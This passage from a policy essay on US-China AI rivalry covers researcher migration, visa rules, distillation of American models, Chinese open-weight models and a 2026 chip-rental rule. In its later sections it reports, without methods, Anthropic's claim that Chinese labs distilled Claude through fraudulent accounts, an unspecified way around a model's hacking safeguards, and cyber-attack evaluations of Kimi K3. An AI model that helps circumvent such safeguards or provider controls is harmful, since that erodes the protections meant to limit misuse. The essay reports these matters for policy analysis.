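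### The security case

Chinese technology theft is well documented. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked as an engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI while secretly setting up his own AI company in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet engine technology from an engineer at GE Aviation, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Ji Chaoqun, who had come to Chicago on a student visa, worked under Xu's direction and collected information on engineers whom the ministry might recruit.

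Researchers also carry knowledge that isn't written down. Someone who has spent three years at a leading laboratory knows which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. That knowledge could save a rival months, and export controls on chips don't prevent its transfer. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to assist state intelligence work, and Beijing can put pressure on relatives in China, so a researcher may become a risk unwillingly.

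Supporters of Proclamation 10043 can add that it makes little sense to train a rival's weapons engineers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated in 2018 that China's military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities over the previous decade, and reported that some had hidden their military affiliation. A single thief can hand over the work of thousands of people, so supporters can favor the proclamation without believing that most Chinese students are spies.

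These arguments support some of the measures much better than others. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, two years after the China Initiative ended, so they didn't need it to pursue theft. The cases over grant forms protected few secrets, since most of the professors did basic research that they intended to publish. Screening applicants with military ties has a stronger justification, although its effect depends on whether those students would have stayed after their studies or gone home.

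In *China's Approach to Tech Talent*, a paper for CSET, Zwetsloot points out that Chinese officials see America's ability to keep Chinese talent as a serious obstacle to their technological ambitions. He advises Washington to avoid broad restrictions that could weaken this advantage. He also expects that restrictions by the United States alone will generally fail, because a researcher it turns away can acquire similar skills in another advanced country.

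### Did more researchers leave?

Restrictions can shrink America's share of AI talent in three ways: fewer Chinese researchers arrive, more of those already in America leave, and more spend their whole careers in China. The China Initiative was most likely to make people leave, because it threatened scientists who already had American jobs.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2023) traced scientists of Chinese descent through the affiliations on more than 200 million papers. It counted a scientist as having left if their papers listed an American university one year and a foreign one later. A summary from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, reports that departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China.

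The researchers also surveyed scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and received 1,304 replies. *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023), an article on Phys.org, reports that 72% of respondents felt unsafe, more than a third felt unwelcome and 86% found it harder to recruit the best foreign students than five years earlier. SCCEI adds that 61% were considering leaving the country and 45% were avoiding applying for federal grants.

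The survey is good evidence of fear, though the most worried scientists may have been the most likely to reply, and there is no matching survey from before 2018. It is harder to tell how many departures the Initiative caused, because departures had been rising steadily for years before it began and the later figures also cover the pandemic years. A 75% rise is also a small increase in absolute numbers if few people were leaving to begin with, and SCCEI notes that most of these scientists intended to stay.

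The study covers all the sciences, but AI researchers seem to have been much less likely to leave. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. All had papers that year at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were in other countries.

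That is almost the same as the earlier pattern. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* found that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. The follow-up covered only 100 people, so chance could move the number who went to China by several in either direction. A small increase might therefore not show up, but a mass departure of established AI researchers would have.

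One likely reason for the difference is that AI researchers depend less on the government. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 were working for American companies, where they didn't have to fill in the federal grant forms that got professors into trouble. Private pay also rose quickly during these years.

The few who leave can matter a great deal. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities. Yang Zhilin, who had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and many American start-ups build on them. China gained more from Yang, as it did from Qian, than the number of departures suggests. But the American government expelled Qian, while there is no evidence that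 it drove Yang away, and an ambitious founder had good reasons to start a company in China anyway.

### Where the top researchers train and work

The think tank MacroPolo built the best-known measure of the talent gap, the Global AI Talent Tracker. For 2019 and 2022, it sampled NeurIPS authors and recorded where each had studied and where each worked, using the country of the first degree as a rough guide to origin. MacroPolo closed in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, continued the series with the 2025 conference.

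| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, share working there | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Sheehan and Zhuang give slightly different figures for 2022, with 42% working in the United States and 28% in China, but the direction is the same.

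The American share fell from 46% to 34%, but the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States probably rose by about half, because the conference accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022. China's number grew much faster. The United States still attracts far more researchers than it loses. In Carnegie's sample, 2,145 more researchers worked there than had taken their first degrees there, while China had a net loss of 1,729. For every American-trained researcher in China, there were 30 Chinese-trained ones in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

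American AI has become somewhat more dependent on people from China. In 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. By Carnegie's count, the share with a first degree from China then rose by four percentage points.

The change in method makes the comparison with earlier years less exact. MacroPolo used small random samples, including one of 675 people in 2019. Carnegie used every author with a complete career history on OpenReview, the conference's submission website, which covered more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. Authors write these histories themselves, so if people in China fill them in more often than others do, Carnegie's Chinese share will be too high. A separate analysis by The Economist, which 凤凰网 cites, found that 51% of 2025 authors had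 started out in China, against Carnegie's 57%. The Economist's 2019 figure was 29%, the same as MacroPolo's, so the rise itself is well established.

Conference papers are also a poor guide to who works on the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish relatively little of their best research, so some researchers central to the American lead may not appear in the data. Peking University replaced Google as the top employer of NeurIPS authors in 2025, but it does not train better models than Google.

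### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

DeepSeek is a useful check because its papers name almost everyone who contributed. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public database of research, to look up the 223 people credited on the company's first five main papers. The database had affiliations for 201 of them. More than half of those 201 people (111) had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, 31 of them for just one year.

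In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers that added two more papers, including the one on V4. The list had grown to 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had never been affiliated with an institution outside China, a slightly smaller share than a year earlier. The 80 with American ties were the most cited group, and most of them were back in China.

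Some of the records look wrong. The 2025 study classes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among those who had moved back and forth between the two countries, although according to published accounts he studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China. The supposed American affiliations of DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a fuel-cell company. The database has probably confused some authors with other people of the same name, which would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. The opposite error is also possible, because someone who took a master's degree abroad but published nothing there would seem never to have left China.

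The author lists also include people who weren't researchers. Of the 197 people listed for V3, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business or compliance. Only 10 of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers, so foreign experience was more common in this core group than among the company's staff as a whole.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now produce leading AI researchers without sending them to America, and the evidence supports this even if dozens of records are wrong. But it shows little about whether American restrictions kept these researchers at home. For the restrictions to have done so, most of the researchers must have wanted to study in the United States, and the paper has no data on what they wanted or whether any of them applied for a visa.

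### Visas or better opportunities at home?

Carnegie suggests that more Chinese researchers stay in China because jobs in Chinese AI have become easier to find and American visas harder to get. Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie study, has called China's AI industry "formidable", according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). He wants Washington to repeal Proclamation 10043.

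The figures count only people with papers at NeurIPS, and more researchers in China now meet that standard. This may explain part of the rise in the share who stay, even without any change in where people go. Suppose that in one year the conference accepts papers from 100 Chinese graduates working abroad and 133 working in China, so 57% work at home. A few years later, Chinese laboratories have improved, and the conference accepts papers from the same 100 abroad and 222 in China. The share working at home is now 69%, although nobody has changed where they work.

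By a rough estimate, Proclamation 10043 could explain a noticeable part of the rise in the share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors working in China, but not most of it. Carnegie's percentages imply that about 14,600 authors in 2025 had first degrees from China, so the 12-point rise since 2022 represents about 1,750 people. If the rule kept out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year and a tenth of them were in AI, it would have blocked 1,500 to 2,500 AI students between 2020 and 2024. If a quarter of those had a paper at the 2025 conference and all had stayed in China, that would be 375 to 625 people, or between a fifth and a third of the rise. The tenth and the quarter are guesses, and the quarter is probably generous.

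Student numbers also suggest that the rule was not the main cause. According to Open Doors, an annual survey of foreign students in the United States, the number of Chinese undergraduates fell by about 41% between the 2019–20 and 2023–24 academic years, compared with about 10% for Chinese graduate students. The rule applies only to graduate students, so something else must have caused most of the decline. The pandemic is an obvious candidate, since undergraduates usually pay their own fees and can easily choose another country. However, the survey covers every subject, so it might not reveal a fall among the very best AI students.

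Chinese universities have added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, over 300 of them at the country's most elite universities, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* Their first students would have graduated around 2022, in time to publish at the 2025 conference. In 2020 China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with half a million in the United States.

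AI jobs in China also improved. Sheehan and Zhuang observe that five or ten years ago China had few opportunities to work at the frontier of AI, whereas now Chinese researchers can do so without moving across the world or working in a second language. CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a commentary by a Financial Times writer, reports that more Chinese entrepreneurs see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. According to Stan, Chinese AI and chip companies have also been giving engineers shares to keep them.

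Some Chinese students blocked by American visa rules probably went to other rich countries instead. Singapore's two leading universities both entered Carnegie's top 20 employers in 2025. But if the rules were the main reason for staying in China, one would expect many of the blocked students to make such a move, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* describes China as training and keeping more of its researchers instead of losing them to Britain or the rest of Europe. Better prospects in China easily explain why fewer would choose London. American rules can't directly explain that choice, although Britain has security checks of its own.

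星島日報's *頂尖華人科學家正在加速離開美國* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the growing departure of leading ethnic Chinese scientists from the United States to fears for their safety and to cuts in research funding, a cause unrelated to security policy. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) likewise describes a growing number of AI researchers moving back to China. Both reports are more recent than Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, so departures may have risen since 2025.

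Researchers could separate these explanations better by comparing graduates of Chinese universities that the Proclamation covers with graduates of similar universities that it doesn't. If the share going to America fell equally in both groups after 2020, the rule made little difference. The comparison is difficult because the government keeps its list of universities secret, but researchers could infer fairly well from visa refusals which ones are on it.

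### How much 100 researchers change the gap

When researchers leave the United States, where they go makes a large difference to the talent gap. Suppose the United States has 1,000 top researchers and China has 800, a gap of 200. If 100 of those in the United States join Chinese laboratories, each country has 900 and the gap disappears. Each move narrows the gap by two, because the United States loses a researcher and China gains one. If the same 100 go to Singapore or leave AI research, the United States has 900, China still has 800, and the gap falls by only 100.

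By this arithmetic, if two-thirds of the people who left in Xie and colleagues' data went to China, the gap shrank by about 167 for every 100 who left. Of the original 100 AI researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, 10 went to China and 3 went elsewhere over six years, which reduced the gap by 23.

Keeping a student out can have the same effect as driving a researcher away. If 90 of every 100 Chinese doctoral students in AI would have stayed in America, the United States loses 90 researchers by turning away 100 students. If those 90 all remain in China and in the field, China has 90 more researchers than it would have had, and the gap shrinks by 180. But the United States also avoids training the 10 who would have gone home, and lowers the risk that any of the other 90 would commit theft. The American loss is smaller if most of the excluded students would have returned anyway, which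 is plausible for people with close ties to the military, and larger if the rule also deters students it doesn't cover.

These sums count people, and nobody knows how to convert them into months of model capability. Researchers also need computing power, so one who leaves a well-equipped American laboratory for a Chinese one short of chips may produce less, at least for a while, and China's gain would then be smaller than America's loss. The sums also can't account for theft, because one engineer with the right files could help a rival more than 100 honest recruits.

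In the earlier formula, *d* − *a* + *b*, a researcher who leaves for China makes *b* more negative and *a* larger, while a policy that stops a theft adds to *d*. The policies also take effect at different speeds. A ban on chip sales can hurt a Chinese laboratory within months, whereas a student whom Washington refused in 2020 would have finished a doctorate around 2025 or 2026. Most of the loss of experienced researchers that the Proclamation caused in American AI is therefore only starting to appear. If Amodei is right that the critical period falls before 2030, keeping out new doctoral students in 2026 will hardly affect who leads during it, and losing senior researchers would matter far more.

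### How Beijing recruits and restrains researchers

China was trying to bring scientists home long before the chip controls. Its best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and attracted about 7,000 people in its first decade with high salaries and large research budgets. Some contracts paid scientists who kept their American jobs, which led prosecutors to Lieber. After serving his sentence, he moved to China, where he now has a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

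Recruiting people with no ties to China has proved harder. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that Beijing has made recruiting them a national priority over the past two years, offering a new visa for scientists and generous grants. China's growth in talent still comes overwhelmingly from people who grew up there.

Beijing has also begun to restrict their foreign travel. Since early 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). By September, officials were telling some executives at AI and chip companies that their spouses and children needed permission too, even for short trips. China already had such limits for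 nuclear scientists, important university researchers and heads of state companies, as 吳 (2026) notes in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*.

Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 give officials a broader legal basis for stopping citizens from leaving China. The rules now cover anyone officials consider a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that the terms are vague and that outsiders will learn what they mean only from how officials apply them.

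Bloomberg traces part of Beijing's concern to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, which the Chinese government later forced Meta to undo. This suggests that officials fear losing people and technology to American money at least as much as they fear American espionage. Their concern also casts doubt on the view that Chinese researchers now prefer to stay, because the government wouldn't need to ask researchers' families for travel plans if it were confident of that.

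The travel limits may backfire in the same way as American visa rules. Researchers with international ambitions may leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. The limits came too late to explain any of the rise in Carnegie's 2025 figures. But from 2026 onwards, a further rise in the share of Chinese researchers working at home will be harder to interpret, since some of them will be there only because officials won't let them leave.

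## Limits on access to American models and the spread of Chinese open models

Chinese laboratories can learn from American AI without hiring researchers or importing chips, by asking American models questions and training on the answers. American companies have been trying to stop this since 2024, and for 18 days in June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to two of the most advanced American models. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have been letting anyone download their models.

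### Closed accounts and a licence for a model

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) says its absence spurred Chinese companies to build their own models, but Chinese censors would have been unlikely to let the public use ChatGPT anyway. Anthropic did not sell its Claude models in China either, though Chinese companies could use them through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route to any organisation more than half owned by companies from China or other excluded countries, wherever it operates.

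One of Anthropic's worries was distillation. The company's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax held over 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, about 150,000, or 1% of the total.

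In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies took up the complaint, accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models and calling distillation "the core" of their development strategy (Caixin Global, *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless, pointed out that American companies also distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). By mid-October Washington had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). So far the crackdown has consisted mostly of technical defences that American companies built themselves.

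On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The department reportedly acted because there was a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. The directive departed from the department's consistent position that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US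 lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

The directive did little to hold China back, because Anthropic already barred Chinese companies and 18 days is too short to delay anyone much.

### How much Chinese models gained from distillation

An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered. The Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The documents show that distillation is common in Chinese industry, but not how good the models would have been without it.

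In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) thinks outsiders have overstated how much distillation helps. He grants that answers from a leading model give a weaker one a good start in learning to reason, but he does not expect Chinese laboratories to suffer massively if they lose access to American models.

The amounts of text involved are small. DeepSeek trained its V4 on 33 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens of output from American models would be 0.03% of that. But laboratories use such output mainly in the last stages of training, where a few good examples can have a large effect. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used only 10,750 examples, built from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, to train one of Alibaba's models further.

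Data from Anthropic's Fable 5 seems unlikely to explain the whole of Moonshot's Kimi K3, though the American agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of it. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on 12 June, just after releasing it, and restored access on 1 July. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so it had a few weeks at most to use the data, which is only enough time to refine a model it had already built.

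Better evidence came in November, after the defences had improved, when the Chinese laboratory Z.AI missed its planned release of GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay in part on safeguards against distillation. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new limits on computing power threatened a longer delay. On this account, which rests on a single anonymous source, the safeguards caused a modest delay of perhaps a month. That fits the prediction in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that ending distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories more than the big technology companies.

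The delay may also shrink with time. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers, so a laboratory can distil without using Claude or GPT.

I would count only a small part of Chinese laboratories' distillation of American models as acceleration provoked by the chip controls. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that part of distillation's appeal, when computing power is scarce, is that an answer that took a lot of it to produce can be reused many times. But distillation is cheap for everyone, and American companies do it too, so Chinese laboratories would surely have distilled American models without the controls. Anthropic also says that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

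Distillation can shrink a lead but not reverse it, because the model being trained needs a stronger one to learn from. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Releasing open-weight models suits a company that is short of chips. Serving millions of users takes many processors, but users of an open-weight model can run it on hardware they own or rent from someone else. A Chinese laboratory can therefore reach customers in countries that have plenty of the Nvidia chips it cannot buy.

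Publishing a model also lets outside developers adapt it to new tasks and make it run on other machines. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with outsiders' adaptations and found that the best adaptations often matched or beat the originals. The advantage shrank as models grew, so this unpaid work helps least with the large models that determine who leads.

Competition inside China also encouraged companies to release open models. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had argued for closed models, but the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, five months after DeepSeek's R1 made openness fashionable. Z.AI and Moonshot also became more open. The commitment to openness has limits, though. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

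The Chinese state also encourages openness. Its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 promoted open-source communities, and the AI Plus plan of 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. But a government strategy already favoured open and collaborative innovation in 2015, seven years before the chip controls.

### Did the controls make China more open?

Jin and colleagues looked for a link between American policy and Chinese interest in open AI. They counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Forks are copies of that code that developers make in their own accounts. The study compared the weeks before and after four American measures: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the further controls of December 2024.

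Around these events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers the study associates with China, and by 0.012 among those it associates with the United States. The difference is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. Jin and colleagues also compared these projects with GitHub projects unrelated to language models, which helps to rule out a general rise in Chinese activity as the explanation.

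The weak point is that they used the hour of the day to decide who was Chinese. They assigned everything from hour 0 through hour 17 to China and everything later to the United States, so the "Chinese" group covers 18 hours out of 24. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's usually are, that group includes the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York.

The timing is also a problem. DeepSeek released V3 24 days after the December 2024 controls, and a famous new model gives people a reason to copy code regardless of American policy. The CHIPS Act was mainly a subsidy for American factories, so it isn't obvious why it would have driven Chinese programmers to open models.

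Even a perfect count of Chinese forks would show only that developers were using open software, not why Alibaba or Moonshot chose to publish weights. Jin and colleagues write that containment "is associated" with a more open ecosystem, and their study design does not support a causal claim. The chip shortage probably made openness more attractive, but Chinese companies had enough other reasons that many would have published their models anyway, as Meta did in the United States with no restrictions on the chips it could buy.

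### What adoption figures can show

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models made up 17.1% of downloads and American developers' models 15.8%. Much of the rest went to models from individuals and informal groups. OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests on to hundreds of models, measured use instead of downloads in its *State of AI* (2025). Chinese open models' share of its weekly traffic rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13% over the year.

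Whether developers have made more versions of Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama depends on which models are compared. In the leaderboard data that Jin and colleagues used, which run to March 2025, developers had made 207 versions of a small Qwen model and 55 of a similar Llama model. For a somewhat larger pair, they had made 33 versions of the Qwen model and 287 of the Llama model.

Download figures do not measure a lead in capability, because they leave out the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which put the United States ahead but cannot be downloaded. Developers also choose models for other reasons, such as cost, whether the model is small enough for their hardware, and what its licence allows. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives an example in which the licence mattered. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train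 its Inkling model. The Chinese licence allowed this, but American companies' terms forbid the same use of GPT or Claude.

Sequoia invests in AI companies and has its own interest in cheap models, but the example matters for the sum *d* − *a* + *b* because Chinese openness speeds up some American laboratories as well as Chinese ones. It probably helps second-tier laboratories more than the leaders, which have better models of their own to learn from.

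### Weights that nobody can recall

When American officials became alarmed about Fable in June 2026, Anthropic could switch it off everywhere. Moonshot couldn't do that with Kimi K3. Once people have copied a model's weights, neither its maker nor the American or Chinese government can withdraw them, repair a fault in every copy or stop users from training away the model's safeguards.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests of K3 by British and American government institutes. On a simulated company network with 32 steps to a complete break-in, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the break-in in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which the best closed models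 achieved on about 20 of the flaws. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

So K3 was well behind, but it could occasionally break into a weakly defended network by itself. An American lead is useful to defenders because it gives them time, between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first open one, to find and repair flaws before everyone has that ability. An American company that pauses does not lengthen that time if Chinese laboratories keep publishing open models.

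Open models help defenders too. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others argued that those who protect networks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. This argument is strongest for organisations that can afford to use open models well, and much weaker for a small hospital with old computers. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which were lobbying against Chinese open models that same week, compete with those models.

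Moonshot took some account of the danger in its next major release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test, but the score was still far above the previous model's. This is presumably because a model with a good knowledge of software can work out much of how to attack it. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and anyone with the data and enough computing power can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

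Moonshot still made a real sacrifice, because it competes on test scores. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the dangerous rival is one that takes more risk because it is behind, and in this case Moonshot took somewhat less. Anthropic has warned that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It accuses Moonshot of such distillation, but Moonshot added a weak safeguard of its own.

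### Countries that build neither

The June directive hurt America's allies more than China. Businesses and governments that had built Fable into their work lost it without warning, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with GPS, which the United States kept the ability to deny to others in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

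Few countries can build their own leading AI models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for the most advanced systems, and training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate that running an open model on domestic computers for government and essential services costs tens to low hundreds of millions. Since many of the strongest open models are Chinese, a country that wants to protect itself against losing access to American models may well end up using a Chinese one.

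There is little sign yet of a large shift. In an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, about 70% of projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The index came out in April 2026, before the directive, so a later edition would be a fair test of whether the directive changed any country's plans.

Relying on Chinese models also carries some risk. China's draft export controls exempt open-source releases, but Beijing could drop the exemption, and there were reports in July that Washington was considering limits on access to Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and the machines to run them. A government that does this can keep using a model even if China or the United States later restricts access. For the same reason, a dangerous model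 can't be withdrawn once others have copies.

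## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese laboratories had access to more American chips than the official sales figures include. Smugglers brought restricted Nvidia chips into China, and data centres elsewhere in Asia legally rented such chips to Chinese companies. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals, and a week later it added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List.

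### How much got past the controls

*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so they would raise the total in H100-equivalents. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's entire 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, though the smuggled chips probably arrived over more than one year.

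SemiAnalysis first suspected smuggling because factories were shipping far more AI chips than it could find in data centres outside China. Its public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures.

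Legal trade explains some of that mismatch, because the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. The average server in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade cost $350,000 to $450,000, and only a machine full of AI chips costs that much. They put the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, or about half a million H100-equivalents if most were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts depends on earlier years and on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to its clients, so outsiders can't easily check it.

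Renting was legal because the Commerce Department didn't count it as an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the department said in a 2009 official opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity over the internet. However, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). ByteDance therefore couldn't freely put its own H100s in a Malaysian data centre, but it could rent H100s from a Malaysian company that owned them.

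An analyst at Hutong Research, cited by Kok and colleagues, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this overseas supply would reach about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. If one million is 30% of the total, Chinese companies would have about 3.3 million H100-equivalents in all. If 1.1 million of those were smuggled and another million were rented, smuggling and renting would together supply well over half of China's AI computing power. This estimate combines three sources that use different methods, so it could easily be off by a third, but the share was clearly substantial.

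### What the rule requires

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with that phrase in official documents. A Chinese official reading the rule could understandably think that Washington had declared a race to superintelligence, although it mostly concerns ordinary data centres.

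The rule's main provision still applies to shipping chips rather than renting them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that the sender knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner needs a licence then. Data centres already serving them have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

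Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure that the 2022 chip rule introduced. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. With 760 chips instead of 2,048, DeepSeek's 57-day training run for V3 would have taken about five months, and V4's more than a year.

The limit applies to linked data centres combined, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between connected buildings. It seems to allow renting smaller numbers of chips at many unconnected sites. That would be a poor way to train a large model but a reasonable way to run one for customers.

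Social media companies and online retailers can also keep renting chips for the systems that recommend videos and products. The same chips can train a language model, so an inspector would have to find out what software is running on them.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Foreign chip factories must presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they can show otherwise, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer has Chinese connections. This is a belated response to Huawei's use of a front company to obtain processors from TSMC.

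The rule has two gaps that could matter a great deal. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. The department will also consider licences for overseas data centres case by case, without presuming that it should refuse them. Depending on those decisions, the rule could amount to something close to a ban or allow a large licensed trade.

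### The Entity List additions

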